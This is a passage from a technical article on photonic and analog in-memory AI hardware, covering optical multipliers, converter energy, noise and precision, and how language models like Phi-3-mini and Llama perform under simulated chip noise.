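Amplitudes can be negative, so this works for numbers of either sign in a single pass. If each pair of numbers has its own colour of light, the same two detectors add up the whole dot product. In the example, the pairs (3, 2), (1, −1) and (2, 3) give 12.5 + 0 + 12.5 = 25 on one detector and 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 3 on the other, and half the difference is the dot product, 11.

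A core arranges these units in a grid and shares each modulated beam along a row or column. With 12 by 12 units and 12 colours, it performs 1,728 MACs at once from 288 modulated numbers. The optics store no weights, so electronic memory has to supply both sets of numbers and converters have to put them onto the light at every step. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this design is much more energy-efficient than meshes and microring banks, but their comparison is a simulation.

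### Free-space optics

Light can also multiply without waveguides. In *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used an OLED display, a lens and a spatial light modulator. The modulator is a panel whose pixels each pass an adjustable share of the light. The display shows one copy of the activations for each row of the weight matrix, and each display pixel shines on a modulator pixel set to the matching weight. The light from each copy then converges on a detector, which sums the products for that row. With 711 by 711 pixels, one pass of light performs 505,521 multiplications.

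Such large sums need very little light per term. In one test, Wang and colleagues used 0.001 photons per multiplication to compute a dot product with half a million terms, so about 500 photons reached the detector. Chance alone makes such a count vary by about 4%, and the measured error was about 6%.

They also ran a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with a digital processor handling the nonlinear functions. It classified about 99% of 130 test images correctly with 3.2 photons per multiplication, and more than 90% with 0.64. Each image took 89,400 multiplications, for which the detectors received about one picojoule of light. This excludes the energy used by the display, the modulator and the electronics. Wang and colleagues project that a carefully designed system could bring total energy use down to 0.0001 pJ per multiplication.

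Patterned surfaces can also store the weights permanently. McMahon (2023), in *The physics of optical computing*, expects that surfaces of about 100 square centimetres could hold more than a billion weights. Changing the model would require making a new surface.

### Why larger matrices save energy

How much energy an optical multiplication saves depends on how many MACs share each conversion between electronics and light. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) analyses designs in which light carries both matrices. Multiplying an m by k matrix by a k by n matrix takes m·n·k MACs. Only m·k + k·n numbers go onto the light, at an energy of E_in each, and m·n come off it, at E_out each. Dividing by the number of MACs gives

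energy per MAC = E_in/n + E_in/m + E_out/k

Suppose, for illustration, that E_in and E_out are both 1 pJ. If all three dimensions are 8, each MAC uses 0.375 pJ, not much less than the B200's upper bound of 0.52 pJ for an 8-bit MAC. If they are all 128, each MAC uses 0.023 pJ. The dimensions are limited to what the chip can handle at once, because it has to convert the pieces of a larger matrix separately. When a language model generates text for a single user, the batch size n is 1, so each MAC uses at least 1 pJ however large the chip is.

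Designs that store their weights in the optics avoid the E_in/n term, so with an N by N matrix the energy per MAC falls as 1/N. *Optical Transformers* (2023) explains that the precision of a sum depends on the total number of photons at the detector, so doubling the length of a dot product also ideally halves the photons needed for each term. In practice, the electronics that load and detect the data usually use more energy than the light.

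This argument assumes that holding the N² weights takes almost no energy. If every weight has its own heater, the heaters draw power all the time, and their total power grows with N². In a mesh, a larger N also means that light passes through more interferometers in a row, so the laser must be much brighter to make up for the loss. Jahannia and colleagues add that the laser stays on even when the multipliers are idle because data hasn't arrived. A photonic chip that is busy half the time therefore uses about twice as much laser energy for the same job as one that is always busy.

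### Bandwidth instead of speed

Light in a silicon waveguide moves at 30 to 50% of its speed in a vacuum, and Zhu and colleagues note that signals in a good electrical transmission line are about as fast. McMahon considers it wrong to explain the promise of optical computing by the speed of light, though the explanation is common. Shen, who founded the photonics company Lightelligence in 2017, gave it in Physics World's *optical chipmaker focuses on high performance computing*, where he said light travels through circuits much faster than electrons.

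Shen's version is partly true. The long, thin wires on a chip have resistance and capacitance, so their delay grows faster than their length. A waveguide's delay is proportional to its length, which makes light a good way to send one number to many places.

McMahon sees a greater advantage in bandwidth. Light offers about 500 terahertz, 100,000 times the roughly 5 gigahertz at which electronic processors work. A single light source can provide more than ten million separate colours, each of which could carry its own number. The gap is perhaps 1,000 times for individual components, because a transistor can switch in about a picosecond. Processors run far below that speed mainly to avoid overheating.

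Current photonic processors use only a tiny part of this bandwidth because electronics still has to supply their data. Each step on Lightelligence's PACE processor takes 3 nanoseconds. Light crosses the optical matrix in 0.15 nanoseconds of that time, so faster optics could shorten the step by at most 5%.

### Storage, nonlinear functions and size

Light is hard to store, so photonic processors read activations from electronic memory and write them back after each layer. Shen told Physics World that nobody had solved the problem of optical memory, and that he expected hybrids of optics and electronics to remain for at least the next few decades.

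Beams of light normally pass through each other unchanged. This allows many colours to share a waveguide, but it also makes nonlinear functions difficult, because those need the light to change how the material responds to it. Most designs therefore convert the sums to electrical signals, apply the function digitally and modulate a new beam for the next layer. In a network with 80 layers, signals cross between light and electronics at least 80 times for every token this way. However, *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*, an MIT news release, describes a chip that performs all the key steps of a neural network optically, and Penn Engineering has announced a photonic chip for nonlinear functions.

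Optical components are also large. McMahon estimates that at most about a million fit in a square centimetre, compared with ten billion transistors. He points out that these counts overstate the gap, because heat limits a processor to switching perhaps 3% of its transistors in each clock cycle, and one optical component can handle several colours of light. Even at 3%, though, about 300 transistors switch in each cycle for every optical component that fits in the same area.

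### Lightmatter's processor

In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two photonic processors that were much larger and more complete than most earlier ones. Lightmatter's processor combines six chips in one package, with 50 billion transistors and about a million photonic components. It has four photonic tensor cores, each of which multiplies by a 128 × 128 matrix.

According to Zhu and colleagues, Lightmatter's chip sets its weights electrically, with a resistive circuit connected to pairs of photodetectors, rather than with an interferometer mesh. Light distributes the activations, and the chip can change its weights without waiting for a heater or phase-change material.

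Lightmatter reports 65.5 trillion operations per second at 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, using a 16-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale. At that rate, each core multiplies by its full matrix about 500 million times per second. The four cores together perform 65,536 multiplications at a time, while McMahon counts about 4 million per clock cycle for Nvidia's H100.

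The processor ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a reinforcement learning system that plays Atari games. Dumé (2025) adds in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that it also generated literary text and classified film reviews. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), who work at Lightelligence, report in their review *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that ResNet-18 reached 97.8% of its 32-bit accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pictures without retraining. That is a good result for analog hardware, and running several kinds of unmodified networks was an advance on the digit recognition typical of earlier optical chips. But these models are small, and even ResNet-18's 11.7 million weights would fill the four cores about 180 times.

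Each core measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres, according to Dumé, so it holds about 47 weights per square millimetre, compared with 29,000 on IBM's phase-change chip. Lightmatter's researchers say the architecture could grow to 512 by 512 units on one chip. At the present density, such a core would cover about 5,600 square millimetres, several times the largest chip a factory can normally print in one piece, so the components would have to become much smaller. Lightmatter also says that dedicated circuits have to stabilise each of the roughly one million photonic elements, because temperature affects them.

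### PACE and PACE 2

The other processor was PACE (Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine), which Lightelligence released in 2021, four years before the paper appeared. Its 64 by 64 optical matrix has more than 16,000 photonic components and is mounted on an electronic control chip.

Shen's 2017 chip was an interferometer mesh that relied on light waves staying in step across the whole circuit. PACE is incoherent, so it mostly adds brightness instead of amplitudes. Lightelligence's *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2026) reports that the company found this better for controlling precision, changing the matrix and withstanding noise. So neither of the two largest systems uses Shen's design, which started the recent wave of interest. Both also avoid the long chains of interferometers that led Jahannia and colleagues to limit their cores to 4 by 4.

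PACE's main demonstration was an optimisation task, the Ising problem. It involves a set of variables, called spins, that can each take one of two values. Every pair has a preference for being equal or different, and the goal is to satisfy these preferences as well as possible. Dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them is a problem of this kind. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* describes the procedure for 64 spins:

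1. Start with random values and encode them as light.
2. Multiply them by the matrix of preferences, with some noise.
3. Compare each result with a threshold to get new values.
4. Calculate digitally how good the new values are.
5. Repeat 5,000 times and keep the best set.

Noise helps here because it can push the search out of a mediocre solution, and PACE can adjust the amount of noise. Dumé reports that PACE solves an Ising problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. That is probably the time for one step rather than a full solution, since 5,000 steps of 3 nanoseconds each take 15 microseconds. Liu and colleagues put the advantage over commercial GPUs at roughly a factor of 100.

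This task suits PACE unusually well. Each step needs only 4,096 MACs and can't begin until the previous one has finished, so most of a GPU sits idle. Other electronic chips are better suited to it. In *Heuristic recurrent algorithms for photonic Ising machines*, a programmable electronic chip ran a similar algorithm with 100 spins at 63 nanoseconds per step. PACE is still about 20 times faster per step, but on a smaller problem. Its low latency could help with control or trading systems, but is little evidence of how it would perform on large language models, which depend much more on throughput and memory.

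PACE 2 is closer to an AI accelerator than PACE was. Lightelligence introduced the card as Tianshu in March 2025 and announced it as PACE 2 in *SPIE Photonics West* (2026). Its optical matrix is 128 by 128, four times as large as PACE's, with more than 40,000 photonic devices. The light source fits on the card, which plugs into a standard server slot. Lightelligence (2026) presents it as the first use of the technology in commercial AI models and lists support for PyTorch, a common neural-network framework.

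Lightelligence's *PACE 2* lists 4-bit inputs and a peak of 32 trillion operations per second for the optical chip, which corresponds to one full matrix multiplication per nanosecond. The card also has an electronic chip, with the same peak speed, for work that doesn't suit optics.

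## Noise, precision and the cost of converting signals

PACE 2 accepts 4-bit inputs, and the weights on IBM's phase-change chip are about as precise as three- to four-bit digital numbers. Digital chips don't have this limit on precision because their logic gates remove noise at every step. On a chip with a 0.8-volt supply, a gate that receives 0.7 volts registers it as a 1 and outputs 0.8 volts. In an analog array, 0.7 volts represents a different number from 0.8, and later circuits cannot separate the error from the data.

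These errors accumulate when a layer is split across several arrays. If a layer has 8,192 inputs and each array has 256 rows, each output is the sum of 32 readings, each with its own rounding error. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is typically √32, or about 5.7, times the error of one reading. Digital chips also round, but they can finish the whole sum first. An analog device has to round each array's share before adding the shares together, as Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware*.

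### Effective bits

Engineers describe the precision of a noisy signal by the number of bits that would give the same error through rounding alone. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the signal with that of the noise, in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. The conversion is

SNR in dB = 6.02 × effective bits + 1.76

The formula comes from an ideal converter with b bits and steps of size Δ. Its rounding errors are spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with an average square of Δ²/12. A sine wave that fills all 2^b steps has an average square of (2^b × Δ)²/8. Dividing the signal's average square by the error's gives 1.5 × 4^b. Each bit therefore multiplies the ratio by four, which is 6.02 dB, and the factor of 1.5 adds 1.76 dB.

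For example, if the noise amplitude is 1% of the signal amplitude, the signal-to-noise power ratio is 10,000, or 40 dB. Subtracting 1.76 and dividing by 6.02 gives 6.35 effective bits.

| Effective bits | SNR | Noise as a share of the signal | Photons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.8 dB | 5.1% | 384 |
| 6 | 37.9 dB | 1.3% | 6,144 |
| 8 | 49.9 dB | 0.32% | 98,304 |
| 12 | 74.0 dB | 0.02% | 25 million |

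The last column applies to a light detector whose only error is shot noise. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons typically varies by √N, and each extra bit of precision takes four times as much light.

### Errors in memory arrays

The largest error usually comes from writing the weights. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (Sadoun, Farsa and colleagues, 2026) reports that memristor resistance typically varies by 5 to 30% between devices and between writes, though some ferroelectric devices stay below 1%. Checking and correcting each cell, as IBM's chip does, reduces this variation.

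Adding up more cells does little to reduce this error relative to the sum. In a neural network, positive and negative products largely cancel, so the sum grows only with the square root of the number of cells, as does the error. If every cell is off by a random 10%, the SNR stays near 20 dB, or 3 effective bits, however many rows the array has.

The conductance of phase-change cells also drifts, falling roughly as (t/t₀)^−ν, where t is the time since writing, t₀ is the time of the first reading and ν is often around 0.05. At that value, a cell loses 11% of its conductance each time its age grows tenfold, and about half between the first minute and the end of the first year. A single correction factor can undo a loss that all cells share. But if ν differs by 0.01 between two cells, their conductances drift 14% apart by the end of the year. The current through a cell also fluctuates from one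 reading to the next, often by a percent or so.

The wires add an error that depends on the data. Suppose 256 cells along a wire each draw 1 µA, and the wire has a resistance of 1 ohm between neighbouring cells. The voltage at the far end is then about 33 millivolts too low, or 16% of a 0.2-volt signal. Doubling the length of the wire quadruples the drop, which is one reason designers limit the size of arrays.

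SRAM cells avoid drift, but designs that add their currents have errors because the current through a cell changes with the voltage on the wire. In *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulation*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a redesigned cell whose current stayed within 1% over a range of 700 millivolts, compared with about 200 millivolts for simpler cells. Designs that add charge on capacitors have the smallest errors, and their precision is limited by the converter.

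### Errors in optics

Shot noise sets a floor for any optical processor, but the laser also adds noise. A good communications laser has intensity noise of about −150 dB per hertz. Over a bandwidth of 10 gigahertz, this makes the brightness flicker by about 0.3%, which limits the result to 8 effective bits. A brighter beam doesn't help, because the flicker grows in proportion.

Crosstalk is light that leaks into the wrong path. The programmable photonic chip in *LightIN* has crosstalk of −40 dB when used as a switch, so a ten-thousandth of the power leaks. This hardly matters if the detectors only add up brightness. In an interferometer mesh, however, the leaked light interferes with the signal. Its amplitude is a hundredth of that of the beam it leaked from, which can change the brightness of another beam of equal strength by up to 2%.

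Temperature has a much larger effect on microrings. Warming a silicon ring by 1°C shifts its resonant wavelength by 0.07 to 0.08 nanometres. If the ring responds to a band 0.15 nanometres wide, that shift can halve the light it removes. Small manufacturing differences also shift the wavelength. A waveguide one nanometre too wide shifts it by roughly a nanometre, so each ring needs its own tuning.

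*LightCode* (Tomich, Zhong and Englund, 2025) reports that these errors limit photonic processors to about 6 effective bits in practice, and names shot noise and fabrication variation as the causes. *LightIN* reports 6.22 bits on matrices no larger than 4 by 4. Larger circuits have more components that can go wrong, so circuits large enough to be useful may not reach this precision.

### What each extra bit costs

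A common type of ADC compares the signal with the middle of its range, then with the middle of the half that contains the signal, and so on. Each bit takes only one comparison, but each added bit halves the step size, and every comparison has to be accurate to within one step.

At high precision, thermal noise, the random motion of electrons, makes this very expensive. Halving the noise voltage on a capacitor takes a capacitor four times as large, which needs four times the energy to charge. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) combines both effects in a formula fitted to real converters:

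E_ADC = k₁ × (B + log₂(V_DD/V_c)) + k₂ × (V_DD/V_c)² × 4^B

Here B is the number of bits, V_DD is the supply voltage, V_c is the voltage range of the signal, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The first term grows steadily with B, while the second quadruples with each added bit. Many system studies use a simpler rule that falls between the two, in which energy doubles with each bit. Zhu and colleagues apply it to both ADCs and DACs. Adding three bits multiplies the energy by 8 under the simpler rule and by 64 when thermal noise dominates.

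The energy an ADC uses per conversion also depends on its speed. *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (Andrulis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fits a model to published ADCs and finds that energy per conversion is flat at low speeds and rises above a threshold, which is lower for more precise converters. Several slow ADCs can therefore use less energy than one fast one, but they take up more of the chip. Published ADCs with the same precision and speed still differ by orders of magnitude in energy, so the choice of converter can determine whether a proposed design looks good.

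*Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025) reports that analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) use up to 60% of the total energy in recent analog in-memory chips. Converters also add overhead in optical designs. The review *What is next for LLMs?* reports that they occupied more than half of the chip in some photonic accelerators for language models.

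Optical processors also need a brighter laser for higher precision. In Zhu and colleagues' model, laser power doubles with each bit of output precision. This holds when the noise comes mainly from the receiver's electronics, because that noise stays the same as the light gets brighter. Once shot noise dominates, each extra bit needs four times the light. The 6.5 dB lost in a 16 by 16 mesh multiplies the required laser power by another 4.5. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations of 8 by 8 cores, though, DACs and modulators used more energy than either the laser or data movement, and efficiency fell steeply as precision rose.

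### Spreading the cost over a large array

The formula given earlier for optical multipliers also applies to electronic arrays. With N inputs, M outputs and weights that stay in place, it becomes

converter energy per MAC = E_DAC/M + E_ADC/N

Tomich and colleagues assume 10 pJ for a DAC conversion and 3.17 pJ for an ADC conversion. On conversions alone, an 8 by 8 array would then use 1.65 pJ per MAC, a 64 by 64 array 0.21 pJ and a 256 by 256 array 0.05 pJ. The B200 uses at most 0.52 pJ for a complete 8-bit MAC, so the smallest array would use more energy than the B200 even before counting the multiplication, while conversions in the largest would use only about a tenth of the B200's maximum. These figures are uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere puts a fast 8-bit ADC and DAC together at 0.025 to 0.08 pJ per sample, at least 160 times less. With those converters, even the 8 by 8 array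 would use far less than 0.52 pJ per MAC on conversions.

The formula also doesn't show that E_ADC depends on N. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that multiplying 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adding 128 products gives a result of about 22 bits, and each doubling of the array adds one more. No practical ADC can capture all of those bits at these speeds.

Large sums are rare. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026), in *SMART-AIMC*, explain that the possible range of a sum grows in proportion to the number of rows, but its typical size grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose each product is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. With 512 rows, the sum could reach 512 in either direction, but its typical size is about 13. A 9-bit ADC that covers the full range has steps of 2, so it delivers only about 4.2 effective bits. To keep the same accuracy relative to the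 signal, such an ADC needs half a bit more each time the number of rows doubles.

The designs that Andrulis and colleagues compared follow this rule. The energy columns give the ADC energy per MAC that the rule implies, relative to the smallest design.

| Values summed | ADC bits | Energy per MAC if each bit doubles the cost | Energy per MAC if each bit quadruples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
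| 512 | 7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8,192 | 9 | 0.125 | 1 |

Larger arrays save converter energy only until thermal noise dominates. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* finds that if the converter must capture every possible value of the sum, the energy per conversion in one capacitor-based design grows with N², and the energy per MAC with N. Another of the designs avoids this because its signal's voltage range also grows with N, but the supply voltage eventually limits that range.

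A large array also has to be full to be efficient. When Andrulis and colleagues simulated an image classifier, the tallest arrays used the least energy on large layers but wasted energy on small ones, which left many rows empty and still required a 9-bit conversion. Over the whole network, sums of 512 and 2,048 values worked best.

### Shared scales and amplification

Lightmatter's method makes better use of a coarse ADC. Basumallik and colleagues, who all worked at the company, describe it as follows:

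1. Divide each block of weights and each block of activations by its largest value, so that both fill the range from −1 to 1. Keep the two scales in digital form.
2. Round the numbers to 8 bits or fewer, and multiply and add them in analog.
3. Amplify the sum before it reaches the ADC.
4. Divide the digital result by the amplification, multiply it by the two scales and add it to the results from other blocks.

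Amplifying by a factor of two lets the ADC capture one more bit at the bottom of the sum and gives up one at the top. This usually pays off because typical sums are small, but any sum that exceeds the range comes out as the maximum. The right setting depends on the number of products in each sum. For ResNet-50, an image classifier that scores 76.13% in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, simulations with an 8-bit ADC gave these accuracies:

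| Products per sum | No gain | Gain 2 | Gain 4 | Gain 8 | Gain 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.74% | 75.65% | 68.44% | 0.65% | 0.10% |
| 32 | 72.36% | 74.98% | 72.93% | 65.07% | 39.76% |
| 128 | 0.66% | 60.80% | 72.98% | 75.23% | 74.26% |

Without amplification, then, a 128-wide array is useless for this network, and with the right amount it loses less than one percentage point.

Basumallik and colleagues estimate that their method needs 8 ADC bits where an earlier one needed 12.5, which cuts the energy of each conversion by a factor of about 23. They assume that amplifying the signal by a factor of 8 takes 8 times the energy, which reduces the overall saving to a factor of 2.8. Chen and colleagues are more sceptical and write that processing the analog signal before the ADC adds significant noise. But Lightmatter used the method on its photonic processor, which ran its test networks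 at close to 32-bit accuracy, so the extra noise was tolerable there. The "16-bit" in that processor's specification probably describes the format of the numbers before and after the optical step, since the method rounds them to fewer bits for the multiplication.

### Slicing, calibration and rewriting

Bit slicing multiplies the number of conversions. Splitting weights and activations into 4-bit halves requires four conversions per sum instead of one. An error in the product of the two upper halves also counts 256 times as much as an equal error in the product of the two lower halves.

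The chip designed by Yang and colleagues becomes much less efficient as precision rises. It reaches 1,023 TOPS/W with 1-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 1-bit outputs, but only 8.4 TOPS/W with 7-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 7-bit outputs, a 122-fold drop. Multiplying more bits accounts for a factor of 14 (28 one-bit products instead of 2), and finer conversions and other overhead account for the remaining factor of about nine. The chip reduces this loss by combining the partial sums for successive input bits on capacitors before converting them. Compared with converting after every bit, this improves energy efficiency by a factor of 1.5 and speed by a factor of 6.6.

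Calibration removes errors that stay the same. The chip measures known inputs, stores a correction for each column or component, and applies it digitally or through a control voltage. This takes time and circuitry, and it has to be repeated as the temperature changes. Calibration doesn't reduce random noise, which a chip can reduce only by repeating the calculation and averaging the results. Averaging reduces the noise by the square root of the number of runs, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many runs.

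Rewriting the cells resets drift, but it soon returns because it depends on the ratio of times since writing. A cell drifts as much between one minute and ten minutes after writing as it does between one day and ten days. Rewriting also wears cells out. IBM's chip uses up to 30 pulses per weight, so a cell that survives 100,000 pulses can be rewritten about 3,300 times. That is enough for nine years of daily rewriting, or less than five months of hourly rewriting.

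### Converters that fit the signal

An ADC can also skip values that hardly ever occur. If each of 256 products of random bits has a one-in-four chance of being 1, their sum could be anything from 0 to 256, but it is almost always between 43 and 85, a range that 6 bits can cover exactly. Kavishwar and Shanbhag developed an algorithm that chooses the converter's range this way and lines its steps up with the possible sums. In their simulation of this case, it used 3 fewer bits than earlier methods and still raised the SNR by 6 dB. The advantage depends on noise being small compared with the gap between possible sums, and on knowing the distribution of the sums, which is less predictable in real networks than with random bits.

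*IMC-CLINIC* pursues a similar goal by a different method, clipping extreme weights and activations so that the sums fill more of the ADC's range. Clipping also distorts the largest values.

Another option is to use high precision only where it is needed. Chen and colleagues calculate how sensitive the model's output is to errors in each channel, group channels of similar sensitivity on the same array, and use 12-bit conversions for the most sensitive channels and 9-bit conversions for the rest. In their energy model, using 12 bits everywhere lowers the efficiency of the analog layers from 25.1 to 15.7 TOPS/W, so this method can save at most about 37% of those layers' energy. In *Analog nanophotonic computing going practical*, Giamougiannis, Tsakyridis and colleagues (2023) demonstrated variable precision on a small photonic processor, aiming for higher speed.

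### Does 4-bit AI favour analog?

The physics supports Lightmatter's argument that lower precision favours photonics. Going from 8 effective bits to 4 raises the tolerable noise from 0.3% to 5% and cuts the light needed to overcome shot noise by a factor of 256. Under the doubling rule, a DAC for 4-bit inputs uses about a sixteenth of the energy of an 8-bit one. An array that slices 8-bit numbers into halves needs four conversions per sum, but only one when the numbers are 4-bit. Digital arithmetic gains less from the same change, a factor of two on the B200 and between 1.7 and 3.6 in the other designs described earlier.

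However, a network that works with 4-bit inputs doesn't necessarily work with 4-bit sums. Digital chips round the inputs and then add the products in a much wider accumulator. An analog chip also rounds the sum, which can fill about 14 bits when it adds 128 products of 4-bit numbers. In Basumallik and colleagues' simulations, reducing weights and activations from 8 bits to 6 made little difference, while changing the number of products per sum could ruin the result. Chen and colleagues' arrays multiply 4-bit slices but still use ADCs with 9 to 12 bits, partly because the slices belong to 8-bit numbers. A true 4-bit model would need somewhat fewer bits.

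The digital 4-bit formats also fit analog arrays badly. In MXFP4, every 32 numbers share a scale, but a wire that adds 256 products can't apply eight different scales as it adds. The array can convert the sum to digital after every 32 rows, which takes eight times as many conversions, although each can use about 1.5 fewer bits. Or it can use one scale for all 256 rows, which causes larger rounding errors in the inputs.

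If the converter figures in LightCode's table apply to 8-bit inputs, a square array needs at least about 26 rows and columns before its conversions use less energy per MAC than the B200's 8-bit MAC. At 4 bits, the DAC's energy falls to 0.63 pJ and the digital MAC's to 0.26 pJ, while the ADC's stays the same if it still has to resolve the full sum. The minimum is then about 15 rows and columns. Lower precision therefore helps analog mostly in small arrays, because large arrays already spread the energy of each conversion over many MACs.

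Chen and colleagues argue instead that digital chips have nearly exhausted this source of savings, because accuracy suffers below 4 bits. Analog designs would face the same accuracy limit, though, and their converters save less with each bit removed at low precision, where the first term of the ADC formula dominates.

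## How well language models run on noisy analog hardware

Language models generate text autoregressively, which means they run once for every token and each token becomes part of the input for all later ones. If noise changes one token, the error can also affect the tokens that follow, unlike in an image classifier, which runs once and gives one answer. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "wine" instead of "water" and then continues a text about wine.

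Most small errors don't affect the output, because the model gives every possible token a score and noise matters only where the best scores are close together. But a long answer contains many such places. Suppose noise causes a mistake that ruins the answer in one token out of a thousand. An answer of 10 tokens then fails 1% of the time, an answer of 200 tokens 18% of the time, and a chain of reasoning with 10,000 tokens almost always. Real models can do better if they correct their mistakes.

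*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) simulated Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, with noise measured on IBM's 64-core phase-change chip. The model's score fell by 2 points on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, and by 21 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that it solves by writing out its reasoning. Scores on two other tests that need only a short answer fell by about 10 points each, so the length of the answer isn't the only factor.

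Most of the chip's noise comes from writing the weights, so each chip runs its own slightly altered copy of the model until someone rewrites the weights. Across ten simulated writes, Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 8 points, so two chips of the same design loaded with the same model could differ noticeably in ability.

### Hardware-aware training

Hardware-aware training exposes a model to simulated errors so that it learns weights that tolerate them. Earlier tests of the method on real chips used networks with fewer than 50 million weights. Büchel and colleagues, who work at IBM and ETH Zurich, applied it to Phi-3-mini and to Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights:

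1. The original model writes 20 billion tokens of training text, which replaces the original training data.
2. The simulator rounds the inputs of each layer to 8 bits, adds random noise to every weight (2 to 3% of the largest weight in its column) and rounds the outputs to 8 bits. The noise is different in every pass, so the model can't adapt to one particular pattern.
3. The training algorithm compares the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the original model.
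4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. This step uses the weights without noise and treats the rounding as if it hadn't happened.
5. It clips the largest weights in each column to a fixed multiple of the column's standard deviation.

Clipping helped more than adding noise, and the two together worked best. The reason lies in how the chip's errors depend on the size of a weight. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, give a formula fitted to the IBM chip. For weights below about 29% of the column's maximum W_max, the typical error is

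σ = 0.014·W_max + 0.224·|W| − 0.72·|W|²/W_max + 0.952·|W|³/W_max²

A weight at a tenth of the maximum, W_max, typically has an error of 30% of its own value, compared with about 10% for a weight at half the maximum. Clipping the largest weights lowers W_max, so the chip can store the other weights at higher conductances, where their relative error is smaller.

The table shows the scores in percent. Both digital 4-bit versions use 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs, and the average covers nine tests.

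| Version | Phi-3-mini, average | Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit digital | 70.0 | 79.9 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Original, with chip noise | 62.0 | 58.5 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| Hardware-aware, without weight noise | 68.4 | 76.2 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Hardware-aware, with chip noise | 66.2 | 71.4 | 40.9 | 30.8 |
| 4-bit digital, fixed input range | 65.7 | 69.9 | 40.2 | 27.0 |
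| 4-bit digital, input range set for each token | 67.6 | 74.8 | 42.4 | 37.4 |

Büchel and colleagues conclude that their models perform about as well under noise as 4-bit digital ones. This holds when the digital models fix the range of their inputs in advance, as analog chips usually do. A digital chip can also adjust the range for every token, with some extra computation, and the 4-bit version that does so beats the analog one on both models. Llama loses 15 points on GSM8K, and 9.5 of them come from the retraining and the 8-bit rounding, before the simulator adds any weight noise.

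Chip noise also reduced the share of harmful prompts that the original Phi-3-mini refused, from 82% on digital hardware to 73%. After hardware-aware training, the model refused 81% with noise. Llama refused 17% of harmless prompts after the same training, up from 8%.

These results come from a simulation calibrated on hardware. Phi-3-mini would fill about 900 of the 64-core chips, and the simulated system computes attention digitally. The additional training took about 230 hours on 96 older GPUs. This is little compared with the original training, but a developer would have to repeat it for every new model.

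### Correcting the errors with small added matrices

Retraining also changes all the weights, so an operator who adapts the model again has to rewrite the cells. Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, leave the stored weights alone and add a correction. For each weight matrix W on the arrays, a digital processor holds two thin matrices A and B, and the layer computes

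y = xW + xAB

If W is 8,192 by 8,192 and A has 8 columns, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.2% as many as W. Training runs the model with simulated noise but changes only A and B. Developers of digital models use the same technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), to fine-tune models with fewer computing resources. On an analog chip, it also lets one set of stored weights serve several tasks, because the operator only has to swap A and B.

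MobileBERT, a model with 25 million weights, ran well in a simulation calibrated on a million phase-change devices. It scored 89.1 at finding answers in a text right after programming and 85.4 after ten simulated years of drift. The digital version scored 89.2.

Llama 3.1 8B did much worse. Li and colleagues tested it with generic random noise of 6.7% and no converter errors. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four endings, the noise cut the score from 78.9% to 29.5%, barely better than guessing, and LoRA raised it to 67.7%. For GSM8K they lowered the noise to 3%, because at 6.7% the model's answers were too poor for reinforcement learning to improve on. The analog model reached 70.7%, while a digital one with similar training reached 85.1%. The 6.7% noise was nominally more than twice as strong as the noise in IBM's training, and these tests didn't clip the weights, which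 probably explains part of the loss of accuracy.

*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) puts A and B on analog arrays too. The cells have a limited number of conductance levels, and many training updates are smaller than the step between levels, so the method adds up updates digitally until they make a full step. It also rescales the inputs and sends the eight channels with the largest values along a separate path, which the simulation assumes to be free of input errors. Under generic noise, an 8-billion-weight Llama scored 31.5% on trivia questions without this treatment of the inputs, 43.9% with it, and 48.4% with perfect inputs. Only the attention weights in 6 of the model's 32 blocks were analog, so the test is only weak evidence of how a fully analog model would perform.

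### Rotating weights and inputs

Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, avoid training altogether. They rewrite each layer so that it computes the same function but exposes less of it to noise:

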